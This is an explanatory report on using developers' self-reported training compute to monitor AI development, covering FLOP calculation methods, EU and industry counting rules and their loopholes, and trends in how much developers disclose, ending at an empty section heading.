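# Self-reported training compute as a basis for monitoring AI development

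## What is training compute, and why would anyone monitor it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Models trained with more compute have usually been more capable, so lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used training compute to identify models that need closer scrutiny. The figure nearly always comes from the company that trained the model. It is a self-report whether the company publishes it in a research paper or files it with a government office, because everyone else relies on the company's own count.

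### Training runs and FLOP

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During a training run, computers feed data through the model and repeatedly adjust those numbers to improve its outputs. Nearly all of this work is simple arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, called floating-point numbers. One addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

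A FLOP count is the total number of operations performed, which is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which manufacturers give in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. It would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. By the same arithmetic, a single A100 would need about ten years for 10^23 FLOP, a thousand years for 10^25 and ten thousand years for 10^26. Real chips reach only part of their peak speed, so they would take longer. Developers therefore spread a training run over thousands of chips.

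The cost in money is less certain. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimates that a training run of 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Heim and Koessler estimate about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. They assumed that an H100, the A100's successor, rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, and they left out staff and preparatory experiments. At their rate, 10^23 FLOP would cost $70,000, several times less than the other estimate, so these estimates are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. They are also dated, because the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that keeps a large database of AI models.

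Hardware on this scale is no longer rare. At $1.80 an hour, $70 million buys about 39 million hours on an H100. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. It could supply those 39 million hours in little more than a day if all its chips were used for the same training run.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate in Epoch's database is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 45 times as much, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. People without access to OpenAI's records inferred both figures from public evidence.

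### Pre-training, post-training and inference

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training covers all later changes to the model's parameters. It includes both fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Developers use post-training to improve a model's reasoning, for instance, or to stop it from helping with malicious requests.

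Inference means running the finished model to answer users. It does not count towards training compute, although it uses the same chips and can extend what a model achieves. For example, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simulated cyberattack exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could finish the exercise with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

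A single model's training compute is only part of the compute a company uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments, and less went to the final training runs that produced its released models.

When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, a single large pre-training run made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an essay by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind. Post-training has since grown much faster than pre-training, so the total now depends more on which stages are counted.

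### Why regulators took an interest

A regulator who wants to find potentially dangerous models early has few good things to measure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and nobody has a reliable way to measure a research team's talent. Chips, however, are physical objects with known specifications, and officials can count them. Compute can also be expressed as a single number, whereas a model's training data and abilities have many dimensions.

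Developers can also calculate compute before a training run starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, whereas they can test a model only once it exists. Heim and Koessler point out that companies make this calculation anyway because they have to budget for the chips. A regulator can therefore require precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, while training is under way.

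Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a rule that applies only to very large runs does not affect universities or most start-ups. This becomes less true as chips get cheaper, because more organisations can afford a given number of FLOP each year.

The most important reason to monitor training compute is its link with capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, a pattern known as a scaling law. Ability at practical tasks tends to improve too, though less smoothly and sometimes in apparent jumps. Companies have invested heavily in compute because of this relationship. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. The link also discourages evasion, since a developer who trains with less compute to escape a rule will, with the same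 methods, get a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk, because compute correlates only imperfectly with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk. They conclude that a compute threshold, meaning a number of FLOP above which a rule applies, should work only as an initial filter. Models above it get a closer look, and tests then determine which safeguards they need. European law already treats online platforms similarly, requiring those with 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they pose. The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a now-defunct US executive order used 10^26.

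Compute may be becoming less useful even as a filter. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some at the frontier of capability, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

### The first proposals

The idea of systematic compute reporting is older than the thresholds. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways AI developers could make claims that others could check. They observed that some research papers already gave compute figures, but without a standard method. Totals were hard to compare because developers mixed different kinds of chip, used arithmetic of varying precision and built on models that someone else had trained. They asked for one or more laboratories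 to account for a single project's compute in great detail and report whether others could adopt the method. They did not recommend a uniform duty to report, because they did not know whether a standard was feasible or who should see the results.

Four years later the discussion had moved from voluntary pilots to obligations. Sastry and colleagues listed required reporting, by both developers and the cloud companies that rent out chips, as one of four ways for governments to gain visibility into AI development. The others were estimates from public information, an international register of AI chips, and technical monitoring of what chips are doing. They thought reports could assure a regulator that nobody was building an excessively risky system, provided the information was accurate, secure, and backed by something like external auditing. Heim and Koessler, writing in the same year, found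 that there was still no agreed method for measuring training compute, the standard that Brundage and colleagues had wanted.

### What people use the figure for, and how accurate it must be

Where a law attaches duties to a particular model, the compute figure only has to show whether the model is above or below the threshold. How accurate the figure must be depends on how close the model is to that threshold. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 94 times the European threshold, so even a tenfold error would not put the model on the other side. But the start-up Inflection announced a total of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for its model Inflection-2, which is so close to the threshold that an error of a few per cent could change the result.

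Outside estimates cannot resolve cases like that. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it believed were below that level but could not confidently rule out. Where developers had published too little, its researchers inferred compute from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the 10^25 threshold.

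An error of a factor of two in one model's compute matters little to people who follow the field as a whole, because AI models differ in compute by many powers of ten. Missing figures do more harm. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, and Our World in Data notes that many of these are the newest leading models. The trend would still be visible if the gaps were random, but they fall where the largest totals are likely to be, so the frontier may look lower than it is. The problem also affects other work that draws on the dataset, including Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual survey, which cautions that it is not a census.

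Forecasters extend these trends into the future, so the growth rate matters more to them than any single total. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. A figure that is wrong by a factor of two therefore misplaces a model on the trend by about five months. If all developers understated their totals by half every year, the growth rate would still be correct. But if they moved from full counts to half counts over two years, true growth of five times a year would look like 3.5 times. Forecasters also need to know how much of the growth comes from longer training runs and how much from larger clusters of chips, which a total alone does not show. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense,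 so growth could slow once developers reach that length.

Monitoring an agreed limit on training requires the most reliable compute figures. If companies or states promised not to train any model above a certain number of FLOP, a party that wanted the most capable model allowed would train right up to the limit. Both honest and false figures would then fall just below it, and an error of 10 or 20% could hide a breach. The count would also have to be complete, and rivals with good reason to be suspicious would have to believe it. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles.

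Some proposals depend heavily on monitoring every large cluster of chips. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, Plan A would let researchers publish better algorithms because every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. The post's writer worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to do so. A single hidden cluster of that size would defeat such a plan, even if the figures for all the others were accurate.

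### Wrong figures, undeclared runs and who can find them

A self-reported figure can be wrong because the developer made an arithmetic mistake, took a narrow view of what to count or deliberately understated the total. The developer can also leave out a run that it should have reported. If a checker learns a known model's size, the amount of training data or the hardware, they can work out roughly what the total should be. Undeclared runs are harder to catch because there is no figure to test, so someone has to notice the chips they used.

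Those chips are easy to overlook in a large company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. On Heim and Koessler's assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 0.25% of that fleet's annual computing capacity.

The chance of discovering a false or incomplete report depends on who receives it. When a developer publishes a figure, anyone can compare it with outside estimates and competitors' totals, but the public is unlikely to learn about a model that the developer never announced. Competitors also read published figures, which gives a company a reason to withhold its own.

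A regulator that promises confidentiality can ask developers for more information. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that developers file the compute used in training, retraining and post-training with a national registry before they release a model, and review the entry twice a year. Companies that failed to comply would pay a percentage of their turnover. Businesses that use a frontier model would have to check that it was registered, so an unregistered model would be hard to sell. This check would not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own use. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a collection of confidential reports would attract commercial and foreign spies, and that staff who moved from the regulator to a competing firm could take valuable knowledge with them.

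An auditor sees the records the developer used to calculate the figure. Anthropic has said it will give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. It also published measures of its compute allocation (how it divides its computing capacity among uses) in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said they were for the public, third parties and governments.

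Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that an auditor who knows how much computing power an organisation has, and how much of it the reported project used, can ask where the rest went. In a company that also serves hundreds of millions of users and constantly runs experiments, other uses take up nearly all the computing power. The auditor can detect an undeclared training run this way only if they can account for those uses to within a fraction of one per cent.

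## How does a developer arrive at a figure?

A developer can calculate training compute with a single multiplication, using either its hardware records or the design of the model. Deciding which work to count is harder, because developers also generate training data, use other models to grade the new model's answers, and run experiments they later abandon.

### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method uses four quantities:

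C = N · L · H · U

The training compute is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak speed the run achieved. In an example from Epoch AI's documentation, a run of 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, an older chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at 30% utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

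The number of chips and the running time come from the developer's logs. The manufacturer publishes the chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format. A chip typically performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A developer that trained in 8-bit format but used the 16-bit speed would report half the true total.

Utilisation is the least certain of the four quantities. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilisation for language models at 20 to 60%. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues) recommends that outsiders who do not know the real value assume 30%.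 The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, also accepts a rougher method in *Measuring Training Compute* (2024), which lets developers leave out utilisation and multiply chip-days by peak speed. At 20 to 60% utilisation, the result would be between 1.7 and 5 times the true figure.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete calculation. Thomson Reuters, an information company, built Thomson-1.0-Large by further training Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. The team used Nvidia's B200 chips, which have a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second.

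| Stage | Chips | Days | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Training on preferred answers (two stages) | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208 | 2.7 | 35% | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224 | 5.7 | 56% | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Models that scored the answers | 32 | 8.4 | 35%, then 56% | 2.6 × 10^22 |
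| Total | | | | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The total depends heavily on the utilisation column. Chen and colleagues measured utilisation while training a smaller model and applied the results to the large one. Assuming a flat 30% instead would have more than halved the total, to 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Their 85% for pre-training is also far above the usual range. They may have used a monitoring tool that records how much of the time a chip is busy, and a busy chip can still run well below its peak speed. The uncertainty about utilisation doesn't affect the model's legal status, since even 100% would give only 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a fourteenth of the European threshold.

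### Counting from the architecture

The other method counts the arithmetic that the model's design requires. For each token of training text, the computer performs a forward pass, which produces the model's prediction. In this pass, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum. These two operations mean that a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter.

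A backward pass then finds out how to reduce the error in the prediction. A model consists of many layers, and the computer makes two calculations for each. It works out how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed, so that it can adjust them. It also works out how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, because it needs this result to adjust the layer before. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per parameter. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter for every token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this reasoning to estimate training compute, and it leads to the standard formula for a model with P parameters and D training tokens:

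C ≈ 6 · P · D

The factor of 6 is an approximation. Epoch AI finds that the backward pass of a network's first layer takes only as much compute as the forward pass, because there is no earlier layer to adjust. If a developer updates the parameters after very few examples, the updates add enough work that the backward pass takes about three times as much compute as the forward pass. Neither exception matters much for large language models, which have many layers and learn from large batches of text.

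Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient historical example because Meta published both of the numbers the formula needs. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, they would have needed about 68 days to do this much work.

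The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the ones before it. This computation grows with the length of the text. According to *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, attention adds 6 FLOP per token multiplied by the text length, the number of layers and the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). The omission is small for Llama 3.1 405B, for which Erben and colleagues report that a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more than the simple formula. Meta trained the model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% of the training used passages of 131,000 tokens. A developer that trained mainly on very long texts would need the detailed calculation.

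According to Kaplan and colleagues, the compute used by attention is negligible when the model's width is well above one twelfth of the text length. The European Commission misstates this test in a footnote to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), where it compares one twelfth of the text length with the number of parameters instead of the width. Any model with a billion parameters easily passes the Commission's version, even if attention accounts for a large part of its compute.

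### Which parameters and which tokens?

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the network's many specialised parts. The unused parts do no arithmetic for that token, so P should count only the active parameters. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Using the total would overstate the model's compute 23-fold. The Commission's annex defines P as the total number of parameters, but offers the formula only for "some dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Erben and colleagues, Epoch AI, and Chen and colleagues all use active parameters for mixture-of-experts models.

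A smaller ambiguity concerns embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left them out of the parameter count, whereas the later Chinchilla study included them. The Forum lets developers ignore embeddings and other minor operations if all such shortcuts together change the total by less than 5%.

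D is the number of tokens the model processes, so a developer that uses the same text several times must count it each time. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters and a dataset of 61 billion tokens. Its developer trained it on the dataset 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting the dataset once would have given less than 10^21 FLOP.

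The two methods should give the same answer, but in practice they often differ. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Even when the results agree, the hardware method is an independent calculation only if utilisation was not calculated from the number of tokens processed per second. Developers often calculate it that way, multiplying tokens per second by 6P and dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. If they put that value into the hardware formula, the chips and the hours cancel out and leave 6 · P · D.

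### What belongs in the total

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to cumulative training compute. According to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act, this includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission published more detailed rules in July 2025, in the annex to its guidelines. These rules do not bind developers, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act. The general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but the annex lists exceptions.

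The Commission uses a narrower count for its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to identify general-purpose models. This count includes only compute that directly updates the model's parameters. A developer can therefore have two correct figures for the same model.

The Forum's brief, which is a year older, has fewer rules and excludes several kinds of work. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a much wider count. They would include all the compute a developer uses to create a model, except compute used only to reduce risks to society and the compute behind free, open resources that the developer obtained from others. They do not discuss every item in the table below, so some entries in their column apply their general rule.

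| Type of compute | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Counted unless the data is public | No rule | Counted |
| Generated samples that the developer discards | Counted if the data is private | No rule | Counted |
| Abandoned versions of the model | Excluded if only people learned from them | Excluded | Counted |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Excluded | No rule | Counted |
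| Training reward models | Excluded | No rule | Counted |
| Recomputation to save memory | Excluded | Excluded | Counted |
| Low-precision operations | Count the same as others | Count the same as others | No rule |

Synthetic data can make a large difference to the figure because generating data sometimes takes far more compute than learning from it. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Language models also generate their own training material during reinforcement learning. Generating each token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so the formula's 6 becomes 8, or more if the developer discards some of the attempts.

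In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, known as the teacher. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but its general rule still appears to cover the compute used to run the teacher to produce private training data. The Commission also excludes the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, but its list of exceptions does not include running them. Chen and colleagues counted the compute used to run the models that scored Thomson's answers, which made up almost 6% of their total.

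The Forum excludes abandoned versions because their training does not carry over into the released model. The Commission's slightly different exception covers exploratory research that improves a model only through the lessons people draw from it, such as an experiment that leads to a more efficient training technique.

To save memory, developers often delete some of the forward pass's intermediate results and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. This is called recomputation. Recalculating everything repeats the forward pass, which raises the work from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The Commission and the Forum exclude the extra work because it does not improve the model. A developer that uses the hardware method has to make sure that its utilisation figure excludes this work too.

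Both bodies count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Erben and colleagues support this because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in either format. They make an exception for experimental models with one-bit parameters, for which they suggest the formula's factor of 6 could fall as low as 0.16. But they calculated the 0.16 from the energy each operation uses, so it does not fit a rule that counts every operation equally.

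Developers also combine models they trained separately. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule, the developer adds up the compute for all ten and gets 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of these figures, 10^25 FLOP, because combining models rarely adds their abilities together. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, though they know of no evidence that anyone does.

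### A model near the threshold

A hypothetical example shows how much these rules can matter. If a developer trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the standard formula gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

Some of the training text is synthetic. The developer used a larger model, with 300 billion parameters that are all active, to generate 10 trillion tokens. It kept the best 2 trillion for training and never published any of them. Generating text requires only forward passes, so the cost is 2 · P · D:

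- The 2 trillion tokens it kept took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate. If only these count, the total is 7.2 × 10^24.
- All 10 trillion tokens took 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If they all count, the total is 1.2 × 10^25.

Whether the model crosses the threshold therefore depends on the counting rule. Under the Commission's annex, the model crosses it because developers must include discarded samples. In a similar example from the annex, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10. All 100 count, since the developer could not have picked out the best ones without generating the rest.

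Other rules would widen the range of totals. Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable synthetic data altogether, for a total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Casper and colleagues would also count the training of the larger model if the developer had built it. If the developer had trained that model on 15 trillion tokens, this would add 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP and bring the total to 3.9 × 10^25. The highest total is 6.5 times the lowest for exactly the same work.

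The developer might even get back below the threshold by publishing its synthetic data. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. That reason does not apply to a company that generated the data itself, but the exemption as written still covers it. Casper and colleagues anticipated a similar loophole and suggest that regulators still count resources the same developer released shortly before it started work on the model, for example within the previous six months.

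The Commission also allows for an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within that margin, and they should document their assumptions. If a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so the model may have crossed the threshold even though the developer followed the guidance. This is possible for any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24. A developer could also report up to 1.4 × 10^25 for a model that is below the threshold.

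The margin covers uncertain measurements, such as utilisation, and does not allow developers to leave out work that should count. Leaving out work can cause an error larger than the margin. If the developer of the hypothetical model wrongly counted only the tokens it kept, it would report 7.2 × 10^24. Even with 30% added, the figure would be 9.4 × 10^24, and the model would seem safely below the threshold when the correct total is 1.2 × 10^25.

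### Should the standard be looser or tighter?

The main argument for a looser standard is that developers cannot count some of this work reliably. Erben and colleagues point to UltraFeedback, a dataset that researchers created with 17 models. Companies have not published the sizes of many of those models, so a developer that trains on the dataset cannot know how much compute went into it. Developers can also reuse synthetic data for many models, and it is unclear which model's total should include the compute used to generate it. Erben and colleagues add that a company should not get a higher total for generating data itself than for buying it.

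These arguments are strong for data from outside. They are weaker for private data like the hypothetical developer's, because that developer ran the larger model on its own chips and has the logs. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that their proposal conflicts with the Act's recital, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

Since thresholds differ by factors of ten, Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked for it. This would save developers work, but if a model's reported total were just below the threshold, the untracked operations could be enough to put it over.

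Leaving out failed experiments also makes sense, since they may add nothing to the model's abilities. If they counted, a wasteful developer's model would look more capable than an identical one from an efficient developer.

Casper and colleagues argue for a tighter standard because developers can shift work into whatever category is exempt. They cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million but excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, V3's teacher. The Commission's exemption for teachers permits the same omission in a compute report. A company could use most of its compute to train a large internal model and release only a smaller one trained on its outputs.

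Counting all of the teacher's compute creates a different problem when a company uses one teacher for many smaller models. Each smaller model's figure would include the full amount, so even a very small model could exceed the threshold. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear, particularly basic research that contributes to several models.

They also want to exempt work that only makes a model safer, such as training it to refuse criminal requests, so that the rules do not discourage it. Erben and colleagues oppose this because such training often also makes a model more capable. Under the Commission's rules, safety training counts if it updates the model's parameters, but safety tests do not count. The exemption may make little practical difference, since Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning for all purposes took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training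 for Llama 3.1 405B.

Casper and colleagues propose a separate spending threshold as a further safeguard. A developer that buys synthetic data from another company may not know how much compute was used to generate it, but it has a record of the price. Human-written data can be expensive and require almost no compute. Using both thresholds would make it harder for a developer to stay below them by switching between the two kinds of data.

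The most useful proposal is an itemised report in which the developer lists each type of work and justifies every estimate and exemption. Regulators could then recalculate the total under a different rule, so the choice between a looser and a tighter standard would matter less. The Commission asks only for a total to two significant figures and a description of how the developer estimated it.

Chen and colleagues' table shows that a team of about three dozen people can produce such a list. But it has a large gap: it starts with the finished Qwen model and leaves out the compute used to train it. The annex includes the compute behind existing parameters that a developer builds on. However, under a separate test in the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the obligations of a model's developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the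 original model's training compute. Thomson's 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP would exceed a third if Qwen's developer had used less than about 1.4 × 10^24, so Thomson Reuters needs that developer's figure to apply the test exactly.

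## How much do developers disclose now, and how has that changed?

No company that builds leading AI models now publishes how much compute it used to train them. OpenAI published this figure in 2020, and Meta did in 2024. Since then, a few smaller developers have begun to publish more, while others publish less.

### From GPT-3 to Llama 4

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 included a table of the compute used to train each size of the model. The largest took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The table also gave the numbers of parameters and training tokens, so readers could check the compute figures with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens.

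OpenAI stopped disclosing training compute in March 2023, when it left the figure out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety. As *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes, the report also omitted the number of parameters, the hardware and how OpenAI built the dataset, so readers could not calculate the total. OpenAI has documented its later models in system cards (reports that mostly cover safety testing), launch announcements and web pages.

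Other developers did not immediately stop disclosing training compute. Inflection announced the total for Inflection-2 later in 2023, and Meta stated in July 2024 that training Llama 3.1 405B had taken 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That was almost twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so at least one company was still disclosing compute for one of the largest models.

Meta then released Llama 4 in April 2025 without a technical report, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In a shorter document, the model card, Meta reported 7.38 million H100 chip-hours of pre-training. That is about 10^25 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation at the chip's 16-bit speed, but the hours cover more than one model.

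Wan and colleagues count the Llama 4 hardware disclosure as a step backwards because Meta had previously given the number of chips (16,000 A100s) and now gave only the type. But chip-hours are more useful for calculating FLOP, since a number of chips gives no total unless readers also know how long the chips ran. The more important loss was the total FLOP figure, which Meta had stated for Llama 3.1 but not for Llama 4.

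### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published since October 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. The researchers give each company one point for each of 100 specific things it discloses about its main model. In the 2025 edition, 34 of the points are for disclosures about the resources used to build the model, 30 for disclosures about the model itself and 36 for disclosures about its use after release.

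Nine indicators concern compute. Two cover the amount used, one for the final training run and one for the whole project, including experiments. The others cover the length of the final run, the type and number of chips, the company that provided them, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the developer divides compute among its teams.

The researchers ask companies to submit their own reports. For the 2025 edition, they contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to do so. The researchers compiled reports on six more from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and gave the same score 89% of the time. Companies could then correct the results or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

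Wan and colleagues gave the 13 companies these scores:

| Developer | Country | Model | Weights | Compute (of 9) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | US | Granite 3.3 | Open | 9 | 95 |
| Writer | US | Palmyra X5 | Closed | 9 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 2 | 66 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude 4 | Closed | 0 | 46 |
| Google | US | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 1 | 41 |
| Amazon | US | Nova Premier | Closed | 1 | 39 |
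| OpenAI | US | o3 | Closed | 0 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 4 | 32 |
| Meta | US | Llama 4 | Open | 2 | 31 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3 | Open | 1 | 26 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | 0 | 18 |
| Midjourney | US | Midjourney V7 | Closed | 0 | 14 |
| xAI | US | Grok 3 | Closed | 1 | 14 |

Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, disclosed the compute for their final training runs. IBM's total score of 95 is the highest in any edition. DeepSeek earned its four points for disclosing the length of its final run, its chips, its provider and its compute allocation, but it gave no FLOP total. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each earned their single point for disclosing that they used their own computing clusters, which doesn't indicate how much compute they used.

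A company's overall score is a poor guide to how much it discloses about compute. Anthropic ranked fourth overall but earned no compute points. A company can also earn a compute point without publishing a number. For example, a developer that rents its chips and lacks the energy data can earn the point by saying so and naming the company that has the data.

IBM's result shows that a large company can answer every compute question, but the models involved are fairly small. IBM said it spent $2 million on the final pre-training run for Granite 3 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $2 million would buy about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold.

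### How much did the scores really fall?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Most of that 17-point fall happened because the researchers scored different companies, though *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) cites it as evidence that companies have not improved.

Four of the 13 companies were new in 2025, and they averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, but the other seven lost about 15 points on average, with the largest losses at Mistral (37), Meta (29) and OpenAI (14).

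Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers adapted 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. Some indicators also became stricter, which accounts for some of the lower scores. For instance, a company could once earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for. The compute indicators changed less than most, mainly to separate the final training run from the work before it, so comparisons of compute disclosure are more reliable than comparisons of total scores.

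Third, fewer companies took part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports, and several used them to reveal their FLOP totals and hardware for the first time. In 2025, only seven of 23 submitted them. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to participate. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled. This may be partly because secretive companies are less likely to volunteer, but a company that submits no report also gives up a chance to publish new figures.

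The clearest evidence that disclosure has declined comes from companies that stopped sharing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs reported training compute of 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure for its next model in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025.

The researchers had not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026, so the latest scores are for models that companies chose as their flagships in May 2025. *MÖVE* (2026), a more recent evaluation of language models for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models and similarly found that compute and energy were among the worst-covered subjects for nearly all of them.

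### Reported, estimated or missing

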